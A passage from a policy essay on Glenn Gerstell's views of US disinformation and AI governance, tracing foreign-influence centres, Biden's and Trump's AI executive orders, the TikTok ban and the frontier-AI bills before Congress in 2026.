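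Others had already discussed the idea. Before the 2020 election, Just Security's *A Model for Countering Foreign Disinformation and Interference in Elections* had cited the counterterrorism center as an example. Carnegie Endowment (2020) objected that such a body would not involve enough people from outside government. This objection is a serious problem for Gerstell because he believed that private platforms now carried much of the responsibility.

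Civil libertarians have a different worry, that the government can suppress speech through private platforms. Michael Glennon, a law professor at Tufts, makes this case in *Symbiotic Security and Free Speech* (2022). He starts from two settled doctrines, that the First Amendment restrains only the government and that the government may express its own opinions freely. Officials can therefore recommend that a platform suppress a post, the platform can comply, and neither has broken the law. Glennon concedes that explicit bargains are rare, but he thinks platforms know what officials want. He also thinks officials can remind platforms how much they depend on Section 230, which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, called a "gift" that Congress could take away. Gerstell had reassured the subcommittee that there was room for regulation because the First Amendment does not apply to private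 businesses, which is the same gap that worries Glennon.

His main example is from October 2020, when the New York Post published emails from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, whose father was running for president. Five days later, 51 former intelligence officials signed a letter saying that the story looked like a Russian operation, though they admitted they had no evidence of Russian involvement. Facebook limited the story's spread and Twitter locked the newspaper's account for nearly two weeks, but the emails turned out to be genuine.

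The example supports Glennon less well than he suggests. The people who signed the letter had left government, and according to his own footnotes, the platforms imposed their first restrictions before the letter appeared. He also cites an FBI communication to Facebook, which is closer to what he needs to prove. In 2024, the Supreme Court dismissed a similar complaint in *Murthy v. Missouri* because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials caused their injuries, so the ruling did not settle the matter.

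Gerstell's answer about difficult lines does not fully meet this objection, because Glennon is mainly concerned with who draws them. Gerstell said he wanted neither the government nor companies to be the final judge of truth, but he did not say who should be. A center could avoid part of the problem by reporting only where a message came from and letting others judge whether it is true. Even then, it could suspect the wrong source, as the signers of the laptop letter did.

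Congress had authorised a center of this kind in December 2019, more than a year before Gerstell proposed one. It opened on 23 September 2022, according to the Wikipedia entry *Foreign Malign Influence Center*, and dealt only with foreign operations. During the 2024 election it worked with the FBI and CISA on regular public updates about Russian, Iranian and Chinese activity, according to The Cipher Brief. The White House was still discussing whether to appoint an "information czar" that October, The Washington Times (2024) reported, so officials evidently did not think the center had solved the coordination problem. The Department of Homeland Security had less success with domestic disinformation, announcing a Disinformation Governance Board in April 2022 and soon abandoning it after heavy criticism.

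Gabbard broke up the Foreign Malign Influence Center in the same reorganisation of August 2025. Her office said other intelligence units already did the center's work and closing it would save at least $7 million a year. It also accused the center and its predecessors of helping censor political opponents, citing the laptop story. The Cipher Brief rejected the censorship charge. A German Marshall Fund analysis said Gabbard had dismantled the last federal body dedicated to tracking foreign influence, after the administration shut related units at four departments and agencies. A 2026 Senate bill would limit the domestic activities of Gerstell's original model, the National Counterterrorism Center, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

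The midterm elections of November 2026 gave some idea of what the government had lost by closing the center. The intelligence agencies still sent Congress a classified assessment of Russian, Chinese and other influence efforts, as Matishak (2026) reported in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*, so Gabbard's office was at least partly right that others could do the analysis. But the channels for warning election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016, according to a CNN report quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). CNN blamed cuts to federal programmes in general, so the center's closure was probably only part of the cause.

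Nobody can say how much this mattered to voters, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* notes that it is notoriously difficult to determine whether a foreign influence campaign has ever swayed an election. The center's history fits only half of Gerstell's diagnosis. The government was slow to open it, taking almost three years after Congress acted, but a new administration closed it because it considered the center useless and dangerous.

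### Open algorithms and better schooling

Gerstell asked for more openness about how platforms decide what to remove and how their algorithms select what people see. Officials would not have to judge whether a post is true, so this avoids much of Glennon's objection. Gerstell did not say who would enforce it or what companies would have to publish. The European Union included such duties in its 2022 Digital Services Act, so American companies now follow European rules on openness, as well as privacy, for the services they offer there.

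His last proposal was to teach digital literacy and civics, which he thought might be the most profound step because educated citizens would be harder to fool. Again, he gave no details. Federal law prevents the federal government from dictating what schools teach, so Congress could do little more than offer money. States can act without Congress, and in 2023 New Jersey and California passed laws to add media or information literacy to school lessons.

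## AI regulation and executive orders

Gerstell made his fullest public comments on regulating AI in November 2023, a few weeks after President Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The Cipher Brief, a national security news outlet, asked him and several other specialists for their first impressions of the order.

### Biden's order of 2023

Biden's order imposed requirements on AI companies under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. Companies training a model that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health had to report the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Most other provisions assigned work to federal agencies. The Commerce Department was to develop watermarks and other ways to expose deepfakes, the National Science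 Foundation was to promote technology with privacy designed into it, and every agency had to appoint a chief AI officer. Biden also told officials to ease visa requirements for highly skilled workers. He left military and intelligence uses of AI to a later memorandum.

Gerstell called Biden's executive order on AI "a really sweeping White House action". He said most executive orders deal with a specific problem, but this one dealt with an entire technology that affects almost everything the government does. An order that broad has to offer something to everyone, because anyone it leaves out will complain. So Biden included provisions for privacy advocates, cybersecurity specialists, immigration reformers and people worried about jobs.

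Gerstell thought the details of the executive order might get lost, since the government cannot give everything priority. He asked what would happen to finance or agriculture if the White House concentrated on defence and intelligence. He expected the White House to give each department broad guidelines and let it work out the rest. The intelligence agencies had used AI for well over a decade, though not generative systems such as ChatGPT, and the NSA already had internal rules for it when he worked there, so the order would reinforce their existing work. Other departments were far behind and faced a big change.

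In 2018 Gerstell criticised Congress for fixing one problem at a time. When the White House later tried to deal with everything at once, he doubted that it could manage the work. The two criticisms are compatible, but they leave a government little room, because narrow rules go out of date and broad ones overwhelm the people who carry them out. Gerstell had suggested a lead agency for cybersecurity in 2017, but he did not suggest one for AI. Such an agency would be hard to design for a technology that both the Treasury and the Agriculture Department use.

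Gerstell was more hopeful about companies. He believed that American firms had recognised that they could not deal with AI alone and needed the government's help, and that the government felt much the same about them. He saw a partial convergence of interests that had not existed a decade earlier. He thought the difficulty would be to find a level of regulation that prevents harm without stifling innovation, but he did not say what that level should be.

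### Coordination, money and authority

Suzanne Spaulding, who had run the Homeland Security directorate that later became CISA, saw the order's breadth as a strength. She said AI is involved in everything the government does, so no single office can be responsible for it. She praised Biden for setting up coordinating bodies across the government early, because the White House had done so far too late on cybersecurity. If those bodies worked, a department that was behind could borrow from one that was ahead, easing the problem Gerstell described.

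Mark Montgomery's view was closer to Gerstell's. Montgomery was a retired rear admiral who had directed the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to study cyber strategy. He gave the order an A for speed and effort, a B for content and a C for execution. Biden had assigned many tasks without money to pay for them. He had also told agencies to recommend regulation in their own fields when many had weak regulatory powers or none. Montgomery asked, for example, who was regulating cloud computing.

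Michael Frank of CSIS, by contrast, reported that many agencies believed they already had the powers they needed to deal with AI in their own areas. He saw only one big gap that Congress had to fill, the limit on visas for foreign researchers. Frank and Montgomery may both have been right, but about different agencies. A bank regulator can already supervise a bank that uses AI to approve loans. But no agency had a statute written for the companies that build general-purpose models, which is why Biden had to use a law from the Korean War. The Cipher Brief noted that the order did not make clear what the government could do if red-team tests showed that a model was dangerous.

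Biden had called for standards for red-teaming, screening synthetic DNA and detecting AI-generated content, but researchers were still working on all of these. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said companies had not adopted certain solutions because the solutions did not exist yet. Neither money nor authority would solve this problem. Gerstell describes government as trailing behind technology, but he leaves out that regulators are sometimes slow because nobody knows what a good rule would require.

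### An order revoked and a law unenforced

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The promised memorandum on military and intelligence uses had appeared only the previous October. The specialists had worried about priorities, funding and lawsuits, and broadly agreed that Congress needed to legislate. But a change of president ended the order before anyone could judge how well the departments would carry it out. The Commerce Department kept one part of the effort, the AI Safety Institute it had set up in the autumn of 2023, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

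A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, but a president can decline to enforce it. Gerstell discussed an example on 31 July 2025 in a PBS interview, *Congress Banned TikTok. So Why Is It Still on Your Phone?* (2025). In April 2024 Congress had given TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, nine months to sell the app or face a ban in the United States. At the time of the interview, Google and Apple still carried TikTok, and Trump had told the Justice Department not to enforce the law while he looked for a buyer.

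Gerstell doubted that Trump had the legal authority to delay enforcing the TikTok law. Prosecutors may overlook minor offenses such as jaywalking, but both parties had voted for this law on national security grounds, and the Supreme Court had unanimously upheld it. Trump said he needed more time to weigh national security and tariffs, but the statute didn't give him the power to delay enforcement for that purpose. It was also unclear who could challenge him in court. Ordinary citizens have no standing to sue, Apple and Google had no interest in doing so, and members of Congress mostly kept quiet.

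Gerstell had thought the TikTok ban was bad policy from the start, so he did not want it enforced for its own sake. He considered the danger to Americans' data fairly low and worried more about disinformation. He would have preferred American oversight of the app, with user data secured inside the country, and he again asked for the general privacy law that Congress had been discussing for 20 years. Congress had called TikTok an urgent threat and adopted the ban without a hearing, and then nothing happened. He compared this to the boy who cried wolf, and his main concern was that Americans would not believe the next warning.

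The TikTok case doesn't fit Gerstell's usual complaint, because Congress moved quickly, perhaps too quickly, and the president then held up the result. Trump eventually got a deal. TikTok completed its transfer to a joint venture with American investors on 22 January 2026, though ByteDance kept just under 20%, according to Khrestin in *America’s uneven approach to China and technology is hurting our national security*.

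In the same interview, Gerstell returned to his comparison with cars and electricity, saying that the country lets inventions flourish, "probably for good reasons", before it regulates them. But he thought this worked badly for Chinese products, because by the time Americans notice the risk, the products are in their homes and hard to remove. His examples were routers, cameras, port cranes and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI chatbot. He called the government's response "whack-a-mole" and wanted a consistent way of judging such products, but he did not think they should all be banned.

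These are his latest known public remarks that touch on AI policy, and he said little in them about the most capable American models. He had said even less about AI in the intervening period. In an interview shortly before the 2024 election, The Cipher Brief (2024) asked whether the government was fast enough to respond to attackers using new technology. Sandra Joyce, the head of Google's threat intelligence group, answered that this was the wrong question because the whole of society had to respond. Gerstell spoke about disinformation, and said that the First Amendment prevents the United States from simply shutting down its sources. The notes for his appearance on The Watchers, a security podcast, list disinformation, Chinese cyber threats and defence supply chains among his subjects, but not AI. He wrote about Section 702 in April 2026 but does not appear to have commented on the AI order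 that Trump signed that June.

### Trump's order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, and federal agencies had to scramble for it along with everyone else, as Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams wrote in CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. This was close to what Gerstell calls a forcing event. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

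The White House planned to sign an order on 21 May and had invited AI executives to the ceremony. It cancelled the signing after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, lobbied against the draft overnight, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The draft had proposed that companies give the government access to their models for 90 days before release. On 2 June, Trump signed a version that shortened this to 30 days. The episode suggests Gerstell was right to call the convergence between companies and government partial.

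*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, goes through the text clause by clause. A company may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The Treasury sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and CISA issues binding instructions to civilian agencies. The last clause on frontier models states that none of this authorizes mandatory licensing.

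Trump's order avoids the breadth that worried Gerstell in 2023, covering cybersecurity but not biological weapons, jobs or privacy. It still divides the work among departments with different abilities, so breadth cannot have been the only cause of that problem. Daniel Remler, one of the CNAS researchers, called the arrangement a "three-headed hydra" and expected constant friction. He could not see why the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, given its experience, was not at least a joint leader. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the center test their models.

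Gerstell had ranked the intelligence agencies furthest ahead among the departments, which helps to explain the NSA's role. Remler accepted that the NSA has the expertise but thought an intelligence agency's involvement might put off allies considering American technology. Landau had objected to the NSA's involvement in civilian cybersecurity for much the same reason.

CISA had lost about a third of its staff since 2025, and the president's budget proposed cutting another $707 million. In his and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations suspected that the Treasury got such a large role because it was one of the few agencies with capacity left. Montgomery's complaint about unfunded tasks also applies to this order, because Trump told budget officials to look for existing grant programmes with money to spare and made the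 whole order subject to whatever Congress had appropriated.

### Too weak or misguided

Many critics thought Trump had done too little. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS accepted that a voluntary arrangement could work for a time, but thought it untenable to leave national security to the goodwill of a few companies. His colleague James Sanders pointed out that the review covers only models a company plans to release. A laboratory could use a dangerous model internally without showing it to anyone, and might do so more often to avoid the review. Mehta and Williams, Gerstell's colleagues at CSIS, who were not speaking for him, doubted that the order would change much in practice because testing agreements were already in place.

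The secrecy of the test bothered several people. Steven Tiell of the Atlantic Council pointed out in deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues' *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* that hospitals, utilities and state governments would have to act on assessments they could not check. Yet the test may also be the order's best idea. Biden had decided which companies must report partly by how much computing power they used, a method that Beier and MacCarthy (2026) call arbitrary in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) that measuring what a model can do is a sounder basis for review, but regrets that Trump laid the foundation for mandatory review and then ruled it out.

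Setting the threshold will be difficult. Vinh Nguyen, writing alongside Ferren, noted that a model that looks unremarkable on its own may become a powerful hacking tool when someone connects it to other software. Too narrow a definition of a covered model will let dangerous models escape review, while too broad a definition will overwhelm the few people able to do the testing. Gerstell had seen the same trade-off in Biden's order as a whole. Nguyen added that AI improves over months, so evaluators who take years will be testing outdated models.

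The physicist Steven Koonin, a fellow at the Hoover Institution, wrote that Trump's thinking rested on a "dangerous confusion", according to the institution's *Hoover Daily Report*. He argued that AI laboratories, unlike nuclear weapons programmes, give off no radiation and leave no seismic traces, and that hostile countries will not obey an order from Washington. He therefore warned against basing policy on controlling AI, which he thought could not be controlled.

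This is a good argument against expecting to keep such capabilities out of other countries' hands. It is a weaker argument against the June order, which mainly tries to give American defenders a head start. Ferren's doubts are a stronger objection to the order because they concern the head start itself. Researchers have already reproduced Mythos's way of finding flaws with models that anyone can download. Fixing a flaw is also often harder than finding it, and many school districts and water plants struggle to install even ordinary repairs, so thirty days may not help them much.

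Others approved of the order's restraint. Kit Conklin of the Atlantic Council thought it struck the right balance between security and competition with China. Lawfare described the postponed May version as about as modest an intervention as the government could have written. But on the day of signing, Kristian Stout warned in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that a voluntary review could turn into a gatekeeping system that favours established companies and gives later administrations power over developers. Companies already had reason to cooperate, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February after the company refused to lift limits on how the military could use its models.

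Stout's prediction has held up better than the forecast that little would change. By the end of July, Beier and MacCarthy were complaining of a "secretive, ad hoc licensing system". They said the administration had used its export-control powers as a "kill switch" on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, so at least some of the pressure came from outside the June review. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that in early December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Six months after disclaiming mandatory licensing, the administration was running something much like it. Frank's agencies were partly right about existing powers, although Congress had not voted to use them this way.

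### Congress in December 2026

By then Congress had many proposals but still had not passed a law on frontier models. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). It would have required independent audits of frontier developers and overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

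Later that month the House science committee approved Obernolte's bill to write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would protect the centre from being undone by a new president, as Biden's order was. On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, a more focused bill that places greater duties on larger developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says these duties include audits, risk assessments and prompt reports of serious safety incidents.

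Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI than before, though McDaniel did not expect a quick result (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). Trump still opposed regulation, Roll Call reported that week (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

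Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, relayed a New York Times report that the bills were also being held up by fights between committees over who would lead, and by the ordinary pace of legislating. Senator Ruben Gallego had proposed a select committee on AI with power to subpoena executives. The committee fights support Gerstell's diagnosis better than the deadlock over Section 702 did, because in 2017 he had named the same kind of dispute as an obstacle to a unified cybersecurity agency.

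By 4 December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills:

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Stage and distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Discussion draft, among the most comprehensive so far |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan, with Jay Obernolte | The least prescriptive of the three |

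Each proposal would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. This would settle what happens after a model fails its tests, which Biden's order had left open. None would override stronger state laws, although the June draft had proposed doing so. States had not waited for federal rules. Illinois, with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, had already required annual independent audits for large models.

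Beier and MacCarthy want Congress to go further and limit the president's use of export controls on AI models. Otherwise, they argue, an administration could bypass the new law whenever it preferred to use its older powers. The experience with TikTok suggests that a president might also not enforce the law, which more careful drafting would not necessarily prevent. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
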